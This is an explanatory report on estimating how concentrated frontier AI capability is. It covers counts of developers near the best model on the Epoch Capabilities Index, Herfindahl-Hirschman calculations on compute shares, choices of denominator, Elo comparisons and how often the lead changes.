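# Forecasting how concentrated frontier AI capability is when it cannot be measured directly

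## What is being forecast, and why it cannot be read off directly

A handful of organisations build the most capable AI models. Nobody publishes how many belong in that group, how far ahead the leader is, or how chips and money are divided among them, so forecasters estimate these things from whatever is public. A typical question is how many developers will be within three months of the best model at the end of 2027. To answer it, a forecaster first has to work out how many are that close today, and even that takes a fair amount of guesswork.

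### The terms of the question

A developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) or Google DeepMind (Gemini). The term excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers in a program to improve its predictions as it works through a very large body of text, code and images. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divide training into pretraining, which produces the general model, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

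Training and inference both use compute, or computing capacity. "Compute" also means the total calculation used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a chip performs). A developer pays the large cost of training before it serves any customers, while each further use costs little. Vipra and Korinek expect this cost structure to push the market towards few producers.

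A frontier model is one that performs within a stated margin of the best model in existence at a given date. The margin can be in months or in points on an index. Without a margin, there is no way to count frontier models.

### Answering it for today

Getting the count for November 2026 would require every developer's best model, a common scale for comparing the models, and a rate for converting points on that scale into months.

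The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, the scale rests on two arbitrary choices, 130 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three months are equal to 3.5 points, which puts the cutoff at 162.5. Fable 5.1 is above the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol is below it, but this doesn't affect the result, because the question counts developers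 and OpenAI already qualifies with GPT-6 Astra.

The count is two on those figures. But a developer half a point below the cutoff could easily belong above it, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for four leading models from 2024 and 2025 are between 2.8 and 5.1 points wide.

The conversion into months is worse. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the best score to 174, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's September figure. Suppose some developer's best model in November exactly matched GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that developer is almost seven months behind. By the calendar it is between two and three months behind, since the frontier itself stood at that level in September. One rule puts it outside the three-month margin and the other puts it inside. (Epoch AI also refits the index as new results come in, which can shift older scores by a few points, so the 8 is approximate.)

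The mismatch between points and months also appears in averages across models. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and an average of four months. At the slope of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the lag is hard to measure because scores rise in jumps and two models rarely score the same. Comparing a trailing model with the nearest frontier model above it errs in one direction, and comparing it with the nearest one below errs in the other. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines and compare those, which is steadier but depends on a slope that is itself uncertain. Globaia reads a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an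 outside evaluation that drew on the company's internal data, as showing that Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, against 15 before. Those figures use Anthropic's own version of the index and include unreleased models. If the whole frontier moved at 29 points a year, three months would be worth about 7 points and the margin would be twice as wide.

Which company appears to lead, and by how much, also depends on the choice of test. Lee splits the ECI by subject and finds GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as the top two on the ECI in November. But on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the model that Fable 5.2 overtook was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's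 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put four companies within 25 points of one another in March on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

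The margin also determines which developers are eligible. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A three-month margin would have excluded all of them throughout, while an eight-month margin would have included at least one for much of that time.

For late 2026, two is the safest answer, but three or four are also defensible, which is a wide range for a question about the present.

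### Proxies and the thing behind them

Each of these numbers is only a proxy for capability. Capability is a latent variable, a quantity we cannot observe directly and have to infer from the indicators it influences, as a doctor infers an infection from a patient's temperature and blood count.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the relation out. In slightly simplified form, a model's score on a given version of a benchmark is

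Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's capability at that date, p the way the testers prompted it or set it up as an agent, r the amount of inference compute they allowed it, j the judge or scoring method, and ε is error. The function h belongs to the benchmark, so a new version of the test means a new h. Costa doesn't fit this equation to data; its use is as a checklist. If a score goes up, θ may have risen, or somebody may have given the same model a larger budget. θ may also be several quantities and not one, which is what Lee's split between mathematics and software engineering looks like.

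Training compute is one of the causes of capability, whereas a test score is an effect of it, so a developer can use a lot of compute without producing a capable model. Revenue and valuation are even less direct proxies. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek measured concentration by visits to chatbot websites and by investors' valuations of the companies. Both measures showed a concentrated market, but they could not have shown whether a developer with few visitors had a model as good as the leader's.

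### Three targets that get confused

"How concentrated is frontier AI?" can mean three things:

- the number of developers at the frontier;
- the leader's distance from the rest;
- the division of resources, such as compute or revenue, among developers.

People slide between these as if they moved together. They needn't. Take five invented developers over two years, with a three-month margin:

| Developer | Months behind, year 1 | Share of compute, year 1 | Months behind, year 2 | Share of compute, year 2 |
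|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 2.5 | 20% |
| C | 5 | 20% | 3 | 12% |
| D | 6 | 15% | 3 | 10% |
| E | 7 | 10% | 8 | 8% |

The number of developers at the frontier doubles from two to four, so by that measure capability has spread out. But A's lead over its nearest rival grows from 1 month to 2.5 months, and its share of the compute grows from 30% to 50%, so the field is more concentrated on the other two targets. This can happen simply because C and D close most of their gap without spending much, by learning from published methods, while A buys more chips.

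"Distance from the rest" hides a further choice. A's lead over the runner-up grew, but the average gap of the other four shrank, from 4.75 months to about 4.1. A forecast about the leader's distance has to name whom it measures the distance to. (The division of resources needs a single summary figure as well, and the usual one is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares.)

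The real field has separated in a similar way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on its original scale, or a little over four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The group included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, setting the pace. Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined but, by this account, still couldn't keep up. Part of the evidence against Google was an informal survey of which coding tools people like, and the appearance of Gemini 4 Carbon near the top of an index in November suggests that the verdict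 may be out of date. The gap between resources and results is better supported. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which rated the developers on data, compute and talent to predict the leader, ranked Google first of five for compute and Anthropic last, but described Anthropic as the leader in model quality.

### What is hidden, and why

Four things that a forecaster would most like to know are wholly or partly out of view.

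The first obstacle is that outsiders may be unable to test the best existing model, because developers finish models months before release or never release them. Three Anthropic models that completed training between July and October 2026 were still internal in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Giving an outsider access only partly solves this. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that the material was commercially sensitive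 and could serve others as a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons apply most strongly to a leading developer's newest work, which the forecast needs data on.

Training compute used to be easier to find. Costa assembled a sample of 62 notable models up to August 2026, which he stresses is not a census. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed model released in 2026. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a measurement of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. A forecaster therefore has only seven data points in this sample for learning how compute relates to capability at the frontier. The missing estimates are concentrated among closed models and have become more common over time, so filling them in from the models that have estimates would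 mean assuming that closed developers behave like open ones.

Even a perfect inventory of chips wouldn't show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic run largely on other companies' hardware. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Second Thoughts reported that in the spring xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was handing its Colossus 1 data centre over to Anthropic. Counting compute by owner would therefore give a very different picture of the industry from counting it by user. Google's total also wouldn't show how much compute its AI developer uses, because the developer shares chips with everything else Google runs.

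The lack of public accounts is the one obstacle that has eased. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) covers Anthropic's listing in November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year. Anthropic's prospectus reports $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 and $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, whereas outsiders previously relied on leaks and guesses. However, the spending figure covers both training and serving customers, and only training spending bears directly on how capable the next model will be. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to listed parent companies that also have other businesses.

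### Who uses the forecast

Regulators need a forecast of concentration to set thresholds. A law that places duties on frontier developers has to define them, often by training compute or revenue, and the threshold stays in force for years while the field changes. If two developers will be at the frontier, a regulator can put staff inside each and negotiate terms case by case. If there will be ten, it needs a general rule, a register and a way to handle firms just under the threshold. The number of developers matters most for this decision, and a regulator who looked only at the leader's share of compute could set the threshold too high.

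The lead and the division of resources matter at least as much to competition authorities. Vipra and Korinek argue that if the market settles on one or a few producers, governments may have to treat them somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access, while watching for predatory pricing and control of downstream businesses. They expected intense competition behind the frontier and saw much less need for competition policy there. A market with ten roughly equal developers would look more like that second market. Their facts date from 2023, but their argument rests on the cost structure, which has if anything become more lopsided now that leading models cost billions.

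People who plan for AI risk disagree about whether it is better to have few or many developers at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek give an argument for each side: competition may push developers to release sooner and spend less on safety, while reliance on one or two models means that a single flaw can spread through the whole economy. It is clearer how the number of developers affects a slowdown. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary one in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (xAI under its new name) supported him, The Indian Express reports. If the frontier consisted of two developers, those four companies would cover it. If it consisted of ten, at least six would be outside the arrangement and close enough to take the lead. How long a leader could pause alone depends on how far ahead it is of the runner-up. A developer with a three-month lead can stop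 for about three months before another catches up, if its rivals keep their present speed.

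## Turning a set of developers into a concentration figure

To state how concentrated compute or revenue is, a forecaster has to reduce a list of how much each developer has to a single number. Two people who start from the same list can reach opposite conclusions because they use different methods to do this.

Compute makes a good worked example because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the same date, December 2025. Epoch AI based them on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. The estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second.

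| Developer | Median estimate, thousand H100e | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 2,219 |

### Five measures

Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the developers' quantities, from the largest down, and T the total. Each developer's percentage share is then sᵢ = 100 × qᵢ / T. With N developers on the list, the usual measures are:

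- the simple count, N;
- the share of the top k, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ;
- the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²;
- the effective number, 10,000 / HHI;
- the gap between first and second, s₁ − s₂.

The count here is five. SpaceXAI adds as much to it as OpenAI, which has almost three times the compute.

The top three hold 73.7% and the top four 90%. These figures would stay the same if Google DeepMind gave a fifth of its chips to OpenAI, since both companies are in the top three before and after. The choice of how many developers to count is also arbitrary.

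The HHI is about 2,220, which means that two units of this compute picked at random have a 22% chance of being used by the same developer. Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight, so OpenAI contributes eight times as many points as SpaceXAI. The lowest possible HHI for five holders is 2,000, when all are equal. Inequality among the developers therefore accounts for only 219 of the points, and the rest come from having five developers on the list.

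The effective number is 10,000 / 2,219, so the compute is as concentrated as it would be if split equally among about 4.5 developers. This number carries the same information as the HHI but is much easier to picture.

The gap between the first and second developers is 2.6 percentage points. It depends only on those two developers and the total, so it wouldn't change if SpaceXAI gave half its chips to Anthropic.

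The gap is also the measure most exposed to error in the estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. If Google DeepMind is at the bottom of that interval and the others are at their medians, Anthropic moves up to second place, 10 points behind OpenAI. If Google DeepMind is at the top, it leads by 11 points. The HHI is 2,219 in the low case, the same as before, because OpenAI's larger share happens to offset the greater equality among the rest. In the high case it is 2,449. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure of the HHI for these five developers without knowing which one leads.

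### The denominator

These are all shares of the five developers' combined total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the much larger world total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

| Denominator | Total, million H100e | The five developers' combined share | Their contribution to the HHI |
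|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 6.1 | 100% | 2,219 |
| World, two-quarter lag | 12 | 51% | 579 |
| World, one-quarter lag | 16 | 38% | 325 |
| All chips sold | 20 | 31% | 208 |

Each developer has the same number of chips in all of these rows, and only the total changes. A larger total shrinks every developer's share by the same factor, and because the shares are squared, their contribution to the concentration figure shrinks by the square of that factor. At 16 million the five hold 38% of the total, so their contribution is 0.38², or about 15%, of what it was when they held all of it.

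Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that United States competition agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, having lowered the threshold from 2,500 in 2023. The five-developer figure is well above that threshold and the world figure is far below it, so only the five-developer figure indicates a highly concentrated market.

The 325 isn't a complete index either, because it leaves out whoever uses the other 62%. Akimitsu's rule for this situation is to calculate shares of the full total, including the unnamed remainder, but to square and add only the shares of the holders he can name. This treats the remainder as a great many tiny holders, so the result is a lower bound. If no unnamed user is bigger than SpaceXAI, which has 3.84%, the remainder can add at most 61.7 × 3.84, or 237 points, and the world HHI is between 325 and about 560. Without that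 assumption, the upper bound is about 4,130, but reaching it would require the absurd case of a single user holding the entire remainder.

The denominator should be the leading developers' combined compute if the question is how evenly matched they are, and the world's AI compute if the question is how much of it a few developers could direct. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* suggests that the AI compute frontier labs don't use goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Most of that has little to do with competition at the frontier, so including it makes the frontier look less concentrated than it is.

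But the five-developer total also depends on which developers are included. Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier efforts, which could be large. If each used as much compute as SpaceXAI, the HHI would fall from 2,219 to 1,679, below the 1,800 threshold. Omitting two developers can therefore affect the HHI more than all the uncertainty about Google DeepMind. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) sensibly gives an HHI for private AI investment in the top three countries and explicitly does not present it as a global figure.

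The figures also change if we assign compute to its owners instead of its users. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and a 25% share contributes 625 points, nearly twice what all five developers combined contribute as users.

### Published indices for AI models

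In his paper, Akimitsu uses the HHI to measure concentration across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to models, and concludes that models are the least concentrated part. Advanced chip packaging, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has 90% of the market, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one company and score about 10,000. For models he gives three figures, about 490, 1,149 and 5,539, the highest of which is about eleven times the lowest.

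The 490 comes from counting the models that each developer released in 2025. The 1,149 comes from usage on 20 July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to models from many companies. The 5,539 comes from counting models again, but by the developer's country and for the first seven months of 2026. The three figures therefore differ in what Akimitsu shares out, whom he shares it among, and when. His paper contains enough detail to separate these, since it also gives the two leading countries' shares of 2025 models (48% and 41%) and of July 2026 usage (66% and 33%):

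| What is shared out | HHI by developer | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025 | about 490 | about 4,100 |
| OpenRouter usage, July 2026 | 1,149 | about 5,400 |

Grouping by country instead of by developer multiplies the index by about eight for models and about five for usage, as expected when dozens of companies work in two countries. The country column doesn't measure concentration among developers, so it doesn't answer a forecast question about them.

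The 5,539 is also fragile, as Akimitsu acknowledges by calling it provisional, because it rests on 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives that figure. If one of the 16 had come from the country with six, the index would be 5,198, about 340 points lower.

A more basic problem with the 490 is what counts as a frontier model. Akimitsu takes his data from Epoch AI and has 164 frontier models for 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released. For 164 models to meet that definition in a year, the entire top ten would have had to turn over about sixteen times. His sample is more likely to be one of Epoch AI's wider categories, such as large-scale models, which has a threshold of 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 had passed by 2020.

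Counting releases also gives a developer with ten modest models ten times the share of a developer with one very good one. Chinese organisations released 48% of the 2025 models in the sample, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. An index of 490 means that many organisations publish large models, but it is weak evidence about how many could match the leader.

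OpenRouter usage at least reflects what people choose. But it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its users are mostly programmers choosing among models, so it probably makes the market look more fragmented than it is. The unit of measurement also matters, because cheap models can process a lot of text without earning much. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with shares of dollars spent on OpenRouter. Concentration among developers has risen 72% when measured in dollars, a trend that the token figures don't show.

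*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculates a separate HHI for each kind of use on OpenRouter during 2025. It finds that a few commercial providers dominate translation, programming, and legal and health tasks. An HHI for the whole market can hide this dominance within particular uses. If one developer held all of one field and another held all of a second, equally large field, the overall HHI would be 5,000, even though customers in each field faced a monopoly.

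*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of AI services, reports an HHI that falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's market share drops from 65% to 34%. The paper labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", but it uses the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated.

### Counting relationships instead of market share

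*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how concentrated business relationships are. The researchers searched the web for news of partnerships, investments and supply deals involving 36 developers of large models, month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. A company's share is the fraction of these relationships that it takes part in. For relationships involving AI models, which cover 1,204 companies, the HHI is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 360 on the usual scale. The effective number of companies is 27.6.

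This 360 is not comparable with Akimitsu's 490 or the 2,219 for compute. Most of the 1,204 companies are not developers. A relationship that the press reports in two different months counts twice, which raises the shares of well-publicised companies. Since every relationship has two ends, a company that took part in all of them, each time with a different partner, would have a share of only 50%, and the HHI would be about 2,500, the same as in a market with four equal firms. Cen and colleagues note that they count relationships, not market strength, and that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

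Their finding about the trend shows how much the formula matters. They report that concentration in the whole network has been rising, based on increases in two measures: the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same share and 1 when one company has everything, and the share held by the top tenth of companies. But they also report a rise in the effective number, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies join a network, because the top tenth then includes more companies and the inequality between big and small grows, while each big company's share may shrink. So their data don't settle whether the network has become more concentrated.

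### Why capability has no shares

An HHI calculated directly from capability scores is meaningless, so it cannot replace these flawed proxies.

A share needs a quantity with a natural zero. Zero dollars is no revenue and zero chips is no compute, whatever units one uses. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such point, since Epoch AI could just as well have set its two reference models at 0 and 20 as at 130 and 150. Take the two leading developers' scores from September 2026, 166 and 164, and add a third developer whose best model is level with GPT-5, at 150:

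- Scores of 166, 164 and 150 give shares of 34.6%, 34.2% and 31.2%, and an HHI of 3,340.
- Subtract 130 from each, and scores of 36, 34 and 20 give shares of 40.0%, 37.8% and 22.2%, and an HHI of 3,521.

The models are the same and so are the distances between them. Only the position of zero has moved. By putting zero far below all three scores one can bring the HHI as close as one likes to 3,333, the value for three equal holders, and by putting it at the third developer's score one can raise it to 5,022. (Stretching the scale, as opposed to shifting it, does no harm, because it multiplies the scores and their total by the same factor.)

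Adding up developers' capability would be meaningless even on a measure with a true zero, such as METR's time horizon. If two developers' models can each handle ten-hour tasks, the developers don't jointly have twenty hours of capability to divide into shares. When one developer buys a chip, others can't use it at the same time, whereas one developer's progress takes no capability away from another. The number of months a developer is behind the leader is more obviously unsuitable for calculating shares, because the leader is zero months behind and would have a share of zero.

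What survives a change of scale is the difference between two scores. It can serve on its own as a measure of one developer's lag. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives an example in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. For a whole field, the replacement for the HHI is a count within a margin:

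N(m) = the number of developers whose best model is within m of the best model of all

With a margin of 3.5 points, N is two both for the scores 166, 164 and 150 and for 36, 34 and 20.

The OECD reports a similar count, finding that the number of developers at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and that they typically stay there for only a few months. But this frontier is based on price as well as quality. A developer can presumably reach it with a cheap model that is well short of the best, so not all eight are competing for the lead.

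A count within a margin is flawed because it includes a developer just inside the margin in full and ignores one just outside. The choice of margin can even reverse a trend. The invented developers A to E were 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 months behind in year 1 and 0, 2.5, 3, 3 and 8 months behind in year 2. With a three-month margin, the number at the frontier rises from two to four. With a two-month margin it falls from two to one, and with a six-month margin it stays at four. A forecaster should therefore give the count at several margins, along with the leader's distance from the runner-up.

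## What published tests show, and the models they miss

Counting developers within a margin requires scoring every developer on one scale, which no single test does. Developers report results on different benchmarks, and even a shared benchmark cannot separate all the models, because old benchmarks are too easy for the newest models and new ones are too hard for older models. Epoch AI addresses this by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from all the results.

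### From scattered results to one score

Suppose model A scores 60% on a mathematics test and model B scores 60% on a coding test, and nobody has run either model on the other test. These results alone don't show which is better. But if a third model has scored 80% on the mathematics test and 30% on the coding test, the coding test is probably harder, so B is probably better. With enough results, this method can be used to compare models that have no test in common.

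*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* turns the idea into one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are similarly hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

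On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, one at 2.5 should score 88%, and one at 3 should score 98%. The first 0.5 increase in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score, but the second adds only 10.

Only the scores are known at the start, so the researchers estimate everything else from them:

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer. That is only about a fifth of all the possible pairs of model and benchmark.
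2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, and compared the scores that the equation predicts with the real ones.
3. They adjusted all the values together until the sum of the squared errors was as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
4. They fixed the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. The researchers put it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and set that test's slope to 1.

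Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results to get the published index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale and 130 and 150 on the index, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. The paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI now measures. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume the steady upward trend in the results.

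The equation fits reasonably well, explaining 81% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google DeepMind's models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field, so a count based on the index can miss a developer that leads in one subject.

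The meaning of the points is also disputed. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The objection matters little for converting points into months, which only requires the best score to have risen steadily in these units.

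### The count in August 2026

A fair count uses scores from the same edition of the index for every developer, which Epoch AI's trend table makes possible for 2 August 2026. The fifth column converts the gap in points to months at a rate of 14 points a year. The last column instead gives the time since another developer's model first beat each score.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind, from points | Months behind, by calendar |
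|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
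| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 147.2–151.9 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 | 12.6 | 11.8 |

Both methods put two developers within three months of the best model and four within six months. The points method puts ten within twelve months, and the calendar method adds MiniMax, for a total of eleven. Nvidia and the French developer Mistral are next, more than a year behind.

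The six-month count is much less certain than the agreement suggests. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI are 0.9 to 1.6 points below the cutoff of 155.5, and their intervals all extend above it. Moonshot and Alibaba are just above the cutoff, with intervals that extend below it. Even with the leader's score held fixed, the individual intervals are compatible with a count of anywhere from two to eight developers.

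The count also goes out of date quickly. When GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, the six-month cutoff rose to 159. If the other developers had released nothing since August, the count would have fallen from four to two. But several released new models, so comparing September's leader with the other developers' August scores would give too low a count.

### The same field on a different index

Elo ratings, by contrast, come from people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where they see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. Stanford HAI found that four companies were within 25 Elo points of one another in March 2026, a result that can be compared with the ECI for the same month.

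A 25-point advantage predicts that people will prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400))), which is close to a tie. On the ECI, OpenAI led at the end of March with GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. Anthropic was 3.1 months behind, Google DeepMind 3.4 and xAI 5.5. The three-month count was one because Anthropic missed the cutoff by less than a tenth of an ECI point.

Part of the difference is due to GPT-5.4 Pro, the expensive version of GPT-5.4, which does more computation for each answer. If we use the ordinary GPT-5.4 instead, which scores 156.5, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both less than two months behind OpenAI, and xAI is 3.8 months behind. Three developers, including OpenAI, are then within three months of the lead. A question about the number of frontier developers should therefore specify whether versions that use extra computation count.

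The rest probably comes from what each index measures. A user who asks for a recipe or an email may get a good answer from either model and choose on style, so Elo can show a tie between models that differ a lot on hard problems. The ECI gives more weight to those problems. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo with a benchmark index, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models (the first principal component). Using 38 models, it tested how well each index predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the index. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points for the benchmark index and 8.0 for Elo.

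That slightly favours an index built from benchmarks, but the target was other benchmarks, which gives such an index an advantage. Elo usefully has no upper limit. But a rating depends on which other models are in the pool, so a 25-point gap in one year may not mean the same as a 25-point gap in another.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of those leads, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as evidence that competition has become much fiercer.

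The lead has passed between companies less often than between models. Epoch AI's August table also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, ending with Claude Fable 5. (Epoch AI re-estimates the scores from time to time, so its June list may differ.) In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model. The other nine moved the lead among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI led for all but 39 of the 635 days between o1-mini in September 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Google DeepMind led for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 in late 2025.

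A typical model leads for seven weeks, but OpenAI held the lead almost continuously for 21 months. A forecaster who used the seven-week figure to predict which company will lead in three months would overestimate the chance that the leading company changes.

Some of the 17 changes of leader may not have happened, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the best score as a new leader, however small. Four were by less than one point: Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The intervals are several points wide, so these are effectively ties.

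### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model close to the frontier spreads that capability to everyone with enough chips to run it, including organisations that could never have trained it. In 2026, open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*), slightly more than the three-month average Epoch AI reported in October 2025.

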